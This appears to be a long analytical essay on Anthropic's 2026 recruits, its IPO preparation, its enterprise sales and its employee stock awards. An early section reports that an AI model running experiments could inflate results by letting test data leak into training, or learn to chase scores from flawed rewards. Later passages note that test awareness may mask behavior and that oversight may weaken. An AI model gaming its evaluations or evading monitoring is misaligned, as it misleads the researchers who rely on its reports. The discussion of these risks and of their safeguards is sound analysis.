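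How much Claude speeds up research depends on which part of the cycle is slow. Suppose people spend four days planning an experiment, writing the code and studying the results, and the chips take six days to run it. If Claude cuts the four days to half a day, the experiment takes six and a half days instead of ten, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. To go much faster, the lab has to run more experiments at the same time, which takes more chips. Karpathy's group is therefore likely to increase the demand for compute even if each of its discoveries saves some.

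Testing many more ideas also produces many more false successes. If Claude tried 1,000 ideas, of which 20 really helped, and a small training run approved 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the others, 16 good ideas and 49 useless ones would pass. Repeating the test independently on those 65 would leave about 13 good ideas and two useless ones, so a second test is well worth running. But the second test would not catch a method that works reliably in small models and fails in large ones.

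More troubling, the model might improve the score without improving the method, for example by letting test text slip into the training data. That lowers the loss because the new model has already seen the answers. Kaplan has described how Anthropic's own training can encourage such behavior. The company runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. Such a model would be a poor judge of its own experiments. People can guard against this by keeping the test text where the model cannot reach it and rerunning the most successful experiments themselves.

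Even a real improvement in loss may matter less than it seems, and a group that judged its work by loss alone could easily overrate it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Reinforcement learning evidently accounted for much of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

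The Miami Herald calls Karpathy's task "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system helps build its successor, which then does the same. The term fits the direction of the work, but people still choose the goals and approve the large runs. Kaplan wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If Claude produces experiments faster than people can check them, that oversight will weaken even if nobody intends it to.

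### How much Claude and better methods contribute

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

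The 26% is hard to interpret. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. The figure also covers all of Anthropic's AI research, so the share in pretraining could be much higher or lower. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check measurements like this one. Until they do, the rise since February is probably more informative than the 26%, if the ratings used the same standard throughout.

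Kaplan was more definite about better methods. Improvements in algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, he wrote on 4 December, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same point that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that progress could speed up further as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs. Karpathy's group is based on this expectation that AI can speed up research.

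"Most" allows exceptions. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the statement would still be true if the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶.

Compute still matters even though the runs are small. At the price assumed earlier, one run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 6% of the roughly $6.5 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. The company also needs compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. A group that gets more out of each experiment could therefore save more money than one that only makes the final run cheaper.

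Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining losses, which labs normally keep secret. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | Not given |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
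| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss fell by 0.029 in the 14 months to April 2026, before Karpathy arrived, and by 0.025 in the next seven months. These figures probably overstate how much progress sped up at about the time he joined, because the earlier dates are releases and the last three are for models still inside the company. Mythos Preview had probably existed for some time before its April release.

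OpenAI's progress also sped up, without Karpathy. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. If the acceleration is real, two rival labs improved their pretraining at about the same time, so one person is less likely to explain the change at either.

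There is also an argument that Claude has helped research less than many people assume. In a recent post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first jump, so the second may have come from Anthropic adopting the same technique later. This is a good reason not to treat the late-2025 jump as proof that Claude speeds up research. It applies less to the fall in pretraining loss during 2026, because that loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins.

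Neither Anthropic nor Karpathy appears to have published results from the new group by early December 2026, and there is no sign that his role has changed. The lack of published results is weak evidence about whether the group has succeeded, because McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even the compute figures had a competitive downside, and a new pretraining method would be far more useful to a rival. The published losses are for whole models, each built by many teams, so they can't be used to measure what Karpathy's group has added.

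The group will also have to wait longer to use its methods in the next large run. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and protecting its models from theft. Karpathy's group is presumably trying to lower pretraining loss, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree on lower limits for it and not go below each one until they can monitor their models well enough.

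Kaplan argues against relying on loss alone because labs would respond by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which could be more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, bad behavior declined as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. OpenAI has found that lower loss also carries a risk, because models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this and expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well, which is plausible, though there is little evidence for it.

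### John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel

John Jumper announced on 19 June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He was a vice president and engineering fellow, according to Singh (2026) in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. He is best known for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work.

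Jumper came to AI from chemistry. He studied mathematics and physics, then simulated how proteins move for his doctorate at the University of Chicago. He had little experience with deep learning when he joined DeepMind in 2017, but Hassabis put him in charge of AlphaFold six months after he finished his doctorate, according to 新智元's *诺贝尔奖得主成Anthropic新员工* (2026).

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, compares a protein's chain with related chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines such clues with what it has learned from known structures to predict where the atoms lie. The team tested it in CASP, a competition to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not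 yet published.

新智元 compares the roughly 200,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment with the nearly 200 million that AlphaFold later predicted. The comparison slightly overstates AlphaFold's achievement, because predictions are less certain than measurements. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small drug molecules.

Jumper did not give a reason for leaving. In his farewell message, he thanked Hassabis for taking a chance on him and called DeepMind a special place, according to 机器之心's *诺奖得主出走* (2026). Constantin's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026) reports that he planned to take some time to recharge before starting and that both companies confirmed the move. Neither Jumper nor the companies announced when he would start or what he would work on, and it is unclear whether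 he had begun work by December.

Jumper's background suggests he will work on scientific AI, but that is a guess. McCann (2026), in *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push*, quotes a prediction that Anthropic would announce a science-focused research agent within a year, but it came from a consultant at The Perfume Shop who had no evident knowledge of Anthropic's plans. Jumper could equally well work on general models, because AlphaFold succeeded largely through clever design and good use of limited data, both of which are valuable in pretraining.

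Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel had also worked on AlphaFold, but more recently they had contributed to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Adler worked on AI coding systems and Pritzel on pretraining. On 25 June McCann, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, wrote that both were preparing to join Anthropic. In late August Nolan (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that they had followed Jumper to Anthropic, which suggests that they had at least left Google.

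Pritzel's and Adler's reasons for joining Anthropic and their jobs there are not public. Pritzel's experience most closely matches the work of Karpathy's team, and Adler's would suit a group that needs Claude to write and run research code. Anthropic could plausibly assign them to that work, but no report confirms it.

Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the departures that summer were generally driven by large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in unlisted companies. Some researchers also disliked DeepMind's shift from open-ended science toward Gemini products. That complaint might apply to three former members of the AlphaFold team, but Anthropic is also a commercial company, and Adler and Pritzel would be moving from one chatbot maker to another.

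The three may also have influenced one another. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* notes that leading researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience with enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists. Adler and Pritzel moved within days of Jumper, which is consistent with the last of these, although there is no evidence that he recruited them.

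CRN published its list 18 days after Jumper's announcement, so timing doesn't explain the omission. Its editors may have wanted people who had already started or, as with Mellet, people whose work was relevant to their readers' business.

### Former technology chiefs without management posts

Anthropic also recruited six former chief technology officers of other companies to research posts between mid-2025 and early 2026. They joined as "individual contributors", employees who do technical work and do not manage others, so their titles do not show their seniority. The Miami Herald lists their former companies as Workday, Instagram, Box, You.com, Super.com and Adept AI.

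The newspaper treats these moves as a sign of conviction because the six gave up seniority and shares to work at Anthropic, but it does not report what Anthropic paid them. A researcher with a large grant of Anthropic shares could easily end up richer than a technology chief at a slower-growing company, so giving up a title is weak evidence of a financial sacrifice. It is better evidence that they wanted to do technical work again, as Karpathy said he did.

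As with Nordeen, the six recruits' job titles are a poor guide to their standing. Someone with no direct reports may have more influence over which experiments the company runs than a manager with a grander title. For Karpathy, better guides than his title are that he reports to Joseph and that Anthropic gave him a new group to help build. No comparable information is available for Jumper, Adler or Pritzel.

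## Selling Claude and preparing to be a listed company

In April 2026 Joe Mellet became Anthropic's head of applied AI for start-ups in the Americas, with the job of winning paying customers for its models. He had spent six and a half years at Google Cloud, where his sales engineers concentrated on venture-backed start-ups that were new to Google's cloud. The applied AI team helps customers build working products on Anthropic's models, and CRN reported that Mellet's task is to enlarge it. He wrote on LinkedIn that it was "time to get back to early stage building and scaling". His customers are start-ups, but Anthropic itself took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of the year.

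### How a trial becomes steady revenue

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so a new account is worth little until the customer's software sends Claude a steady flow of work. Applied AI teams generally bring a customer to that point in five steps. In an invented example, a start-up sells software to landlords. Tenants send in 20,000 repair requests a month, and the start-up pays people to read each one and assign a contractor.

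The applied AI engineer first looks for a task that is frequent, costly to do by hand and easy to check, such as sorting repair requests. If a person earning $30 an hour spends six minutes on each request, the work costs $3 a request, or $60,000 a month for 20,000 requests.

The engineer and the start-up's developers then build a prototype, often within days. They write instructions for Claude, give it access to the building records and the list of contractors, and try it on a few dozen real requests. Many early failures happen because Claude hasn't been given a relevant fact, such as that a building has no gas supply.

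The third step is a proper test, because a good demonstration proves little. The team runs 500 old requests through two models at different prices. It already knows the right decision for each request, and nobody looked at these requests while writing the instructions.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per request | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| Requests handled wrongly | 3% | 8% |
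| Average cost of mistakes per request, at $5 a mistake | $0.15 | $0.40 |
| Total cost per request | $0.25 | $0.42 |

The larger model costs five times as much to run but is cheaper overall. If a mistake cost less than $1.60 to fix, the smaller model would be the better choice. In a test of 500 requests, the gap between 15 mistakes and 40 is too wide to be luck, but with 50 requests the team would be comparing one or two mistakes with four, and that gap could be luck. An Anthropic engineer also has some reason to favor the more expensive model, so a careful customer will repeat the test with a competitor's model.

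Next, the start-up puts the system into service. For the first two weeks, Claude might only make suggestions while staff make the decisions. Then it might handle 5% of requests, and later the rest. The start-up also needs a spending limit, a record of every decision and a plan for when Claude is unavailable.

At this point Anthropic earns $2,000 a month from the larger model, which would hardly pay for the engineer's time. Anthropic makes its money in the fifth step, expansion. If the start-up grows tenfold and gives Claude two more jobs of the same size, its bill reaches $720,000 a year.

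Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending very quickly. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). This measure divides what customers from a year ago pay now by what they paid then, so $100,000 of business had on average become $900,000. Total revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. If the two numbers cover the same period and all customers, nearly two-thirds of current revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year before. Estrada (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO raises the stakes for its enterprise AI business* that, by the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and more than 1,900 of them at least $1 million.

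Customers can cut their use just as easily. In April, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to the expense-management company Ramp. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that this strength could become a weakness if businesses resisted the cost of AI. An applied AI team would then spend more time moving customers to cheaper models, which would lower revenue in the short term but might keep them as customers.

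### Why cloud companies court start-ups early

Mellet learned this work in the cloud business, where providers typically offer young companies credits that pay for computing until they run out. Suppose a provider gives $50,000 of credits to each of 100 start-ups, and each dollar of credit costs it 40 cents to honor. The program costs $2 million. If three of the start-ups later spend $2 million a year each, at a 60% margin, the provider earns $3.6 million a year from them, even if the other 97 fail. The provider gives credits to all 100 because nobody can tell in advance which three will grow.

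The calculation works only if the start-ups that succeed stay with the provider. By the time they succeed, their data is in the provider's storage, their engineers know its tools, and moving would interrupt a growing business. Darren Mowry, who runs Google's start-up business, has said that switching has become much harder now that start-ups rely on a provider's chips, models and software together, according to TBPN Digest's *Google Cloud's Darren Mowry on startups consuming AI credits faster than ever* (2025). He has an obvious interest in that view, but it is plausible for start-ups that train their own models, though less so for those that only send requests to someone else's.

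Anthropic is Google's best example of a start-up that builds on its cloud. Mowry (2025) wrote that more than 60% of the world's generative AI start-ups had been building on Google Cloud and named Anthropic among them. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic had agreements with Google worth about $114.5 billion by October 2026. It also had agreements with Amazon worth about $110 billion, so a start-up that builds on Google Cloud may use other clouds too.

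Start-ups can leave Anthropic more easily than a cloud provider. Replacing Claude with another model means adjusting the prompts and rerunning tests, which may take days or weeks, whereas leaving a cloud provider can take many months. Mellet's team therefore has to show that Claude is worth its price each time a competitor releases something new.

Google, Mellet's old employer, is also a sales partner. Google Cloud offers Claude to its customers, and Anthropic has advertised for a *Google Partnerships Manager, Digital Native & Startups* to find large sales opportunities jointly with Google. A start-up that Mellet once brought to Google may now buy Claude there, and both companies earn money from the sale.

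### Consulting firms and the Claude Partner Network

A start-up with ten good engineers can do most of the five steps itself, but a large insurer often can't, because its records are in decades-old systems, several departments have to approve any change, and thousands of employees need training. Anthropic would need a very large staff to do all this for every such customer, so it leaves much of the work to consulting firms.

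A consulting firm finds a use for Claude in the customer's business, connects Claude to the customer's systems and trains the staff. The customer pays the firm a fee, and Anthropic earns money when the finished system uses Claude. Anthropic's $100 million Claude Partner Network encourages firms to learn this consulting work. Its members include consultancies such as Slalom and Caylent, and the much larger Accenture.

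The sum is small for both sides. It equals about two days of Anthropic's revenue in March, when the company announced it, and if it were split evenly among more than 100 partners, each would get less than $1 million. A firm of Accenture's size is probably more attracted by the fees it could earn from customers who want Claude.

Consulting firms that bill by the hour also gain from long projects, while Anthropic wants the system in service quickly. CRN has reported that Anthropic offers services partners incentives based on outcomes, which should help with this problem. Many firms sell competing models too, which is harder to solve with money, since a consultant who recommended only Claude would be less useful to customers.

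Mellet runs one customer group in one region. Anthropic appointed Paul Smith to run sales as a whole in July 2025, well before Mellet joined, as its first chief commercial officer (Anthropic, 2025). Smith had previously worked at Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow.

### The posts a listed company needs

US securities law requires the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer or controller, and a majority of the directors to sign an S-1. Investors can sue the signatories over serious errors in the filing. After the listing, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's regular financial reports.

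The company also needs internal controls, the routines that prevent mistakes and fraud. For example, the employee who adds a supplier to the payment system should not be able to approve that supplier's invoices. A newly listed company normally has until its second annual report to assess its controls formally, which for Anthropic would be the 2027 report, due in early 2028.

Nasdaq requires an audit committee of at least three independent directors, one of them with financial experience, and gives a newly listed company up to a year to fill it. The committee chooses the outside auditor and supervises its work. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because its founders hold just over half the votes on most matters. A controlled company can skip some of Nasdaq's other rules on independent directors, but it still needs the audit committee. No rule requires a general counsel, though a company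 would struggle to write an S-1 without one.

| Person | Post at Anthropic | Joined | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krishna Rao | Chief financial officer | May 2024 | Chief financial officer of Fanatics Commerce |
| Brian Israel | Chief legal officer | 2022 | Anthropic's general counsel until August 2025 |
| Elena Leichty | General counsel since August 2026 | 2023 | Lawyer at Google for nearly six years |
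| Chris Liddell | Director | February 2026 | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper |

None of CRN's five holds a post of this kind, and three of the four people in the table arrived before 2025.

Rao was Anthropic's first chief financial officer. At Airbnb he had "played a key role" in the company's IPO, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Veteran Krishna Rao Joins AI Startup Anthropic as CFO*. Anthropic may not have hired him to prepare a listing, since its revenue for the whole of 2023 had been only $41 million. Anthropic (2024) said he would handle financial strategy and operations as it expanded. *Anthropic's CFO Wields Power Behind the Scenes*, by Muppidi, Pau and Weinberg, reports that he went on to steer the company through $60 billion of funding and a series of complicated computing deals.

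His department has unusually difficult accounts to prepare. Anthropic issued notes that their holders could exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and under accounting rules Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Such changes in the value of notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. A 1% error in the $72.4 billion would be $724 million, about three-quarters of the operating profit Anthropic reported for the second quarter.

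Anthropic was still building its accounting staff when it advertised for a *Head of Infrastructure Accounting* to "build and lead" the group that tracks computing costs. The advertisement mentions the recently announced $50 billion data center plan, which dates it to late 2025 or soon after. Anthropic also advertised for a *Technical Accountant* to be its leading authority on particular accounting questions.

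Anthropic's public S-1 of 26 October did not include full third-quarter accounts, and some critics accused the company of hiding bad results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that the company was not equipped to produce accounts of the necessary standard within 26 days of the quarter's end. Anthropic published its third-quarter results a week later, 33 days after the quarter ended, which supports his explanation. US rules normally give a newly listed company 45 days to file a quarterly report, so the finance staff were already fast enough to meet that deadline.

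The leadership of Anthropic's legal department changed twice in a year. In August 2025 Jeffrey Bleich, a former diplomat, became general counsel and Israel moved up to chief legal officer, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm’s Funding Push* (2025) reported. In August 2026 Bleich became the company's international special envoy and Leichty replaced him. She had led the lawyers who handle commercial contracts, and Rob Hester, who came from Amazon in 2024, took over that job. 杨, in *Anthropic加速IPO筹备*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting, called the reshuffle a key step toward the listing. Leichty's name appears beside Israel's on the cover of Anthropic's S-1, which supports that view. But a plan to strengthen the company's dealings with governments would explain Bleich's move equally well. He called the envoy's post his dream job, and that same month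 the company named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first chief global affairs officer.

According to WilmerHale's *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era* (2026), Anthropic had a handful of in-house lawyers when Aparna Sridhar, a deputy general counsel, joined from Google in 2024, and by June 2026 she led about a dozen herself. For the offering, Anthropic also used outside lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, a Silicon Valley firm that had worked on Google's 2004 IPO.

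Liddell's appointment best fits the phrase "ahead of IPO". Besides running the finances of three very large companies, he had a key role in taking General Motors public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). He has the financial experience that Nasdaq wants on an audit committee, although that alone does not show that he sits on Anthropic's. Keegan's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic adds veteran executive and former Trump administration official* suggested a second reason for appointing him. Liddell was deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, and Anthropic was on poor terms with Trump's second administration.

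In February 2026 the rest of the board included Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and the two Amodeis (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*). Kreps co-founded the data company Confluent, which went public in 2021. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also chose Vas Narasimhan, who has experience running a listed company in a heavily regulated industry as chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

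### Executives' backgrounds and IPO investors

A prospectus contains short biographies of a company's directors and executive officers, and investors may treat good careers as a sign of a good company. *Stacking the deck* (Higgins and Gulati, 2006) examined how the career histories of top managers at young biotech firms related to investors' decisions at the IPO. Biotech suits this question because firms often go public years before they have a drug to sell, when investors have little else to judge.

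Higgins and Gulati found that it mattered how much the managers had worked for prominent "downstream" companies, meaning those that take over a biotech firm's discoveries, such as large drug makers. The range of employers in the team's past and the chief scientific officer's previous experience also had an effect. Higgins and Gulati interpret all three as signals of legitimacy. If a respected drug company once trusted these people, an outsider can feel safer trusting them too.

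They also tested whether investors were really responding to the prestige of the investment bank, since a strong team might attract a prestigious one. If so, the link between careers and investors' decisions should have weakened once the analysis accounted for the bank's prestige, but it did not.

Experienced people can choose where they work, and they tend to choose firms with good prospects. The method cannot rule out that investors favor the same firms because of those prospects rather than the people. *The Relationship between Venture Capital Backing and the Top Management Team Quality*, a study of a large sample of companies going public, found a link between venture capital backing and the quality of the management team. An investor who pays more for a company with both could be responding to the team, the backers or whatever attracted them.

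An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who leads the company. Bigelow, Lundmark and colleagues (2014) gave MBA students a simulated IPO and varied the number of women in top posts. The students rated companies led by women as less attractive investments, although the leaders' qualifications and the companies' finances were identical. So changing only the leaders can alter how people judge an offering. But the experiment varied the leaders' gender, not their careers, and students with no money at stake may behave differently from fund managers.

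The percentages in these studies shouldn't be applied to Anthropic, because its investors could look at $17 billion of quarterly revenue and few young biotech firms have had comparable evidence to offer. Famous hires should matter less when investors have more financial evidence. The biotech findings do suggest that, of CRN's five, Boyd and Karpathy might have mattered most. Boyd came from Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models to businesses much as a drug company sells a biotech firm's discoveries, and Karpathy has scientific standing. Mellet's name would have meant little to most investors.

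### "Ahead of IPO" as a motive and as a date

The listing plausibly influenced the hiring. By December 2025, two months before Hughes arrived, Anthropic was working through an internal list of changes for a possible IPO, according to Dataconomy's *Anthropic hires legal heavyweights for a potential 2026 IPO* (2025). Investors were certain to ask whether Anthropic could get enough computing power at a price it could afford and whether its customers would stay, and four of the five hires work on one of those questions.

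*冲刺“史上最大IPO”，Anthropic在补哪些课？* (2026), published in August by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, described Anthropic's data center agreements and its new chip design team, with the recruits from OpenAI and Google, as part of the company's explanation to investors of how its costs would fall. The article also mentioned a planned increase in Anthropic's credit line from about $2.5 billion to more than $10 billion, which would let the company borrow more before the listing.

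Anthropic itself offered about 956 million new shares, not counting the banks' extra allotment, so every ten cents on the share price raised about another $96 million. If Karpathy's arrival made investors willing to pay ten cents more per share, it probably repaid the cost of recruiting him. But nobody could detect such a small effect in a price that rose $5 above the top of the planned range within days.

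Growth alone could also explain the hires, without an IPO. Revenue per employee rose nearly fivefold, from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. A private company growing that much faster than its staff would also need people to find electricity, run its machines and look after new customers. When Boyd's move became public in April, Bloomberg Law attributed it to the growing use of Anthropic's products, and Boyd wrote about the effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters in December 2025 that behaving like a listed company was "standard practice" at its size, and that it had not decided whether to list. Companies routinely say this before an IPO, so the statement is weaker evidence than the growth figures.

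Growth explains the five hires better than the IPO does, because it accounts for what each person does. The IPO explains at most why Anthropic might have wanted them a few months sooner. The listing may also have given candidates a reason to accept, since they could expect to sell their shares before long, but that is different from a reason for Anthropic to hire them. For Mellet, "ahead of IPO" almost certainly describes only the timing. The listing could have been a minor motive for hiring Boyd and Karpathy, though no public evidence confirms it. Liddell's is the only appointment for which the listing was probably a substantial part of the reason, and he is not on CRN's list.

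## How shares granted before a listing attract and hold staff

Anthropic pays its employees partly in cash and partly in its own stock, so the approaching listing gave candidates a reason to join. A stock award attracts people because it may become far more valuable after they accept the job. It encourages them to stay because they earn it over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave.

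The terms accepted by the five hires CRN named are not public. An S-1 must describe the pay of the chief executive and a few other top officers, but not that of other staff.

### One grant from offer letter to sale

Suppose an engineer joins Anthropic on 1 March 2026, when a share is worth $25. Her offer letter promises 24,000 stock options and 24,000 restricted stock units (RSUs). Each option gives her the right to buy a share later at an exercise price of $25, which is fixed when the company grants the option. Each RSU entitles her to a share at no charge once she has met certain conditions.

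If the share price rises to $100, she gains $75 by using an option to buy at $25, while an RSU is worth $100. If the price falls to $20, she has no reason to use the option, but an RSU is still worth $20. Options therefore suit a young company whose shares are cheap and might multiply in value. Companies usually switch to RSUs as they mature, because people who join when the share price is high want an award that will keep some value if it drops.

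US tax rules strongly discourage companies from setting a stock option's exercise price below the share's value on the day of the grant. Someone who joins before a big rise in the share price therefore keeps a low exercise price that later recruits can't get.

The engineer doesn't own any of this on her first day. She earns it over time, which is called vesting. A common vesting schedule lasts four years with a one-year "cliff", so she would earn nothing if she resigned before 1 March 2027. On that date she would earn a quarter of each award, followed by 500 options and 500 RSUs every month. Some AI companies have dropped the cliff, and Anthropic may have its own schedule. Under the common one, none of CRN's five would have earned any shares by the day of the listing.

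Private companies often add a second condition to RSUs, requiring the company to go public or find a buyer. They do this because US law treats RSU shares as wages when employees receive them, so without the condition employees could owe tax on shares they couldn't sell. Options can cause a similar problem, because people who leave a company often have only about 90 days to exercise them and need cash for the exercise price and usually for tax on the gain. Some stay in a job because they can't afford to pay. A listing makes it easier to leave, since they can sell some of the shares to cover the cost.

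If the share price is $100 on 1 March 2027, the engineer's first 6,000 RSUs become shares worth $600,000. At a tax rate of 40%, Anthropic keeps 2,400 shares, pays the tax for her and gives her the other 3,600. To use her first 6,000 options, she would pay $150,000 for shares worth $600,000 and owe $180,000 in tax on the gain. She can also wait to use them, because options usually last ten years while the holder stays at the company.

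An employee who wants to sell her 3,600 shares may find that some are still covered by a lock-up, a period after an IPO in which insiders can sell only some of their shares or none at all. Anthropic also requires most ordinary employees to use a 10b5-1 plan after the first two opportunities to sell, according to 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report. Such a plan, named after an SEC rule, sets the timing, amounts and prices of sales in advance, when the employee has no inside information.

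The SEC rule requires ordinary employees to wait 30 days between adopting a plan and making their first sale. Anthropic has doubled the wait to 60 days for many of its staff. If the engineer adopts a plan on 8 March, she can't sell until 7 May. If the price has dropped to $80 by then, her shares are worth $72,000 less, and she has already paid tax on them at $100 each.

On 1 March 2027 she also has 18,000 options and 18,000 RSUs that she has not yet earned. At $100 a share they are worth $3.15 million before tax, and she would lose them all if she left. She keeps the shares she has already earned wherever she works.

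### Where the reported fortunes come from

According to figures Cameron took from Anthropic's registration documents, the company's employees as a whole held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. Each option is worth the share price minus its exercise price, while each of the other awards is worth the full share price.

| | At $83, the offer price | At $97.17, the first close |
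| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of one option | $80.09 | $94.26 |
| 1.8 billion options | $144.2 billion | $169.7 billion |
| 1.1 billion other awards | $91.3 billion | $106.9 billion |
| Total | $235.5 billion | $276.6 billion |

These totals match the "close to a quarter of a trillion dollars" and "over $270 billion" in Cameron's article. They are before tax and normally include awards that staff have not yet earned.

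Some reports gave a much larger total of about $433 billion. Fore (2026) explains in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* that this estimate includes the seven co-founders. Dario and Daniela Amodei each had about 240 million shares before the IPO, according to 虎嗅网, and the other five founders' stakes are about the same size. At $97.17 a share, the seven stakes were worth about $163 billion. Adding them to the staff's awards gives $440 billion, close to the reported figure. Fore also wrote that the total had fallen to about $350 billion when the shares traded near $88. That looks too low, because the same holdings would have been worth about $392 billion at that price.

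虎嗅网 reports a smaller paper gain of $119 billion at the end of September, which covers only the options and uses an earlier share price. Spread over 1.8 billion options, that gain implies a share was worth about $69 at the time.

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, divided an estimated $232 billion among 5,300 employees and got roughly $44 million each. This average is of very little use for estimating what someone who joined in 2026 holds. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of the current staff arrived later. The options' average exercise price of $2.91 also means that most of them were granted long before the five were hired, when the shares were far cheaper. Former employees probably hold some of the awards too, so dividing by the current staff makes the average too high.

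Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that 598 employees, not counting the founders, had holdings worth more than $100 million and up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. By these estimates, nearly half the staff had less than $10 million, and the median holding was roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The figures are approximate because Hill had to model the holdings. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* also links the largest fortunes to early hiring, with nine-figure holdings for people who joined in 2023.

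### Equal grants in February, May and November

Even within 2026, a few months' difference in grant date mattered a lot. Suppose Anthropic gave three recruits RSUs each worth $1 million on the day of the grant. The first received them at February's valuation of $380 billion, the second at May's $965 billion, and the third at the offer price in November.

The gain on each grant is best calculated from the price per share rather than the company's total value, because Anthropic kept creating shares. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the May round's price as $589.01 a share. At a valuation of $965 billion, that implies 1.64 billion shares, but the fully diluted count after the IPO was 18.14 billion. New stock explains only a small part of the difference, so Anthropic almost certainly split each old share into ten. That makes the May price $58.90 in today's shares.

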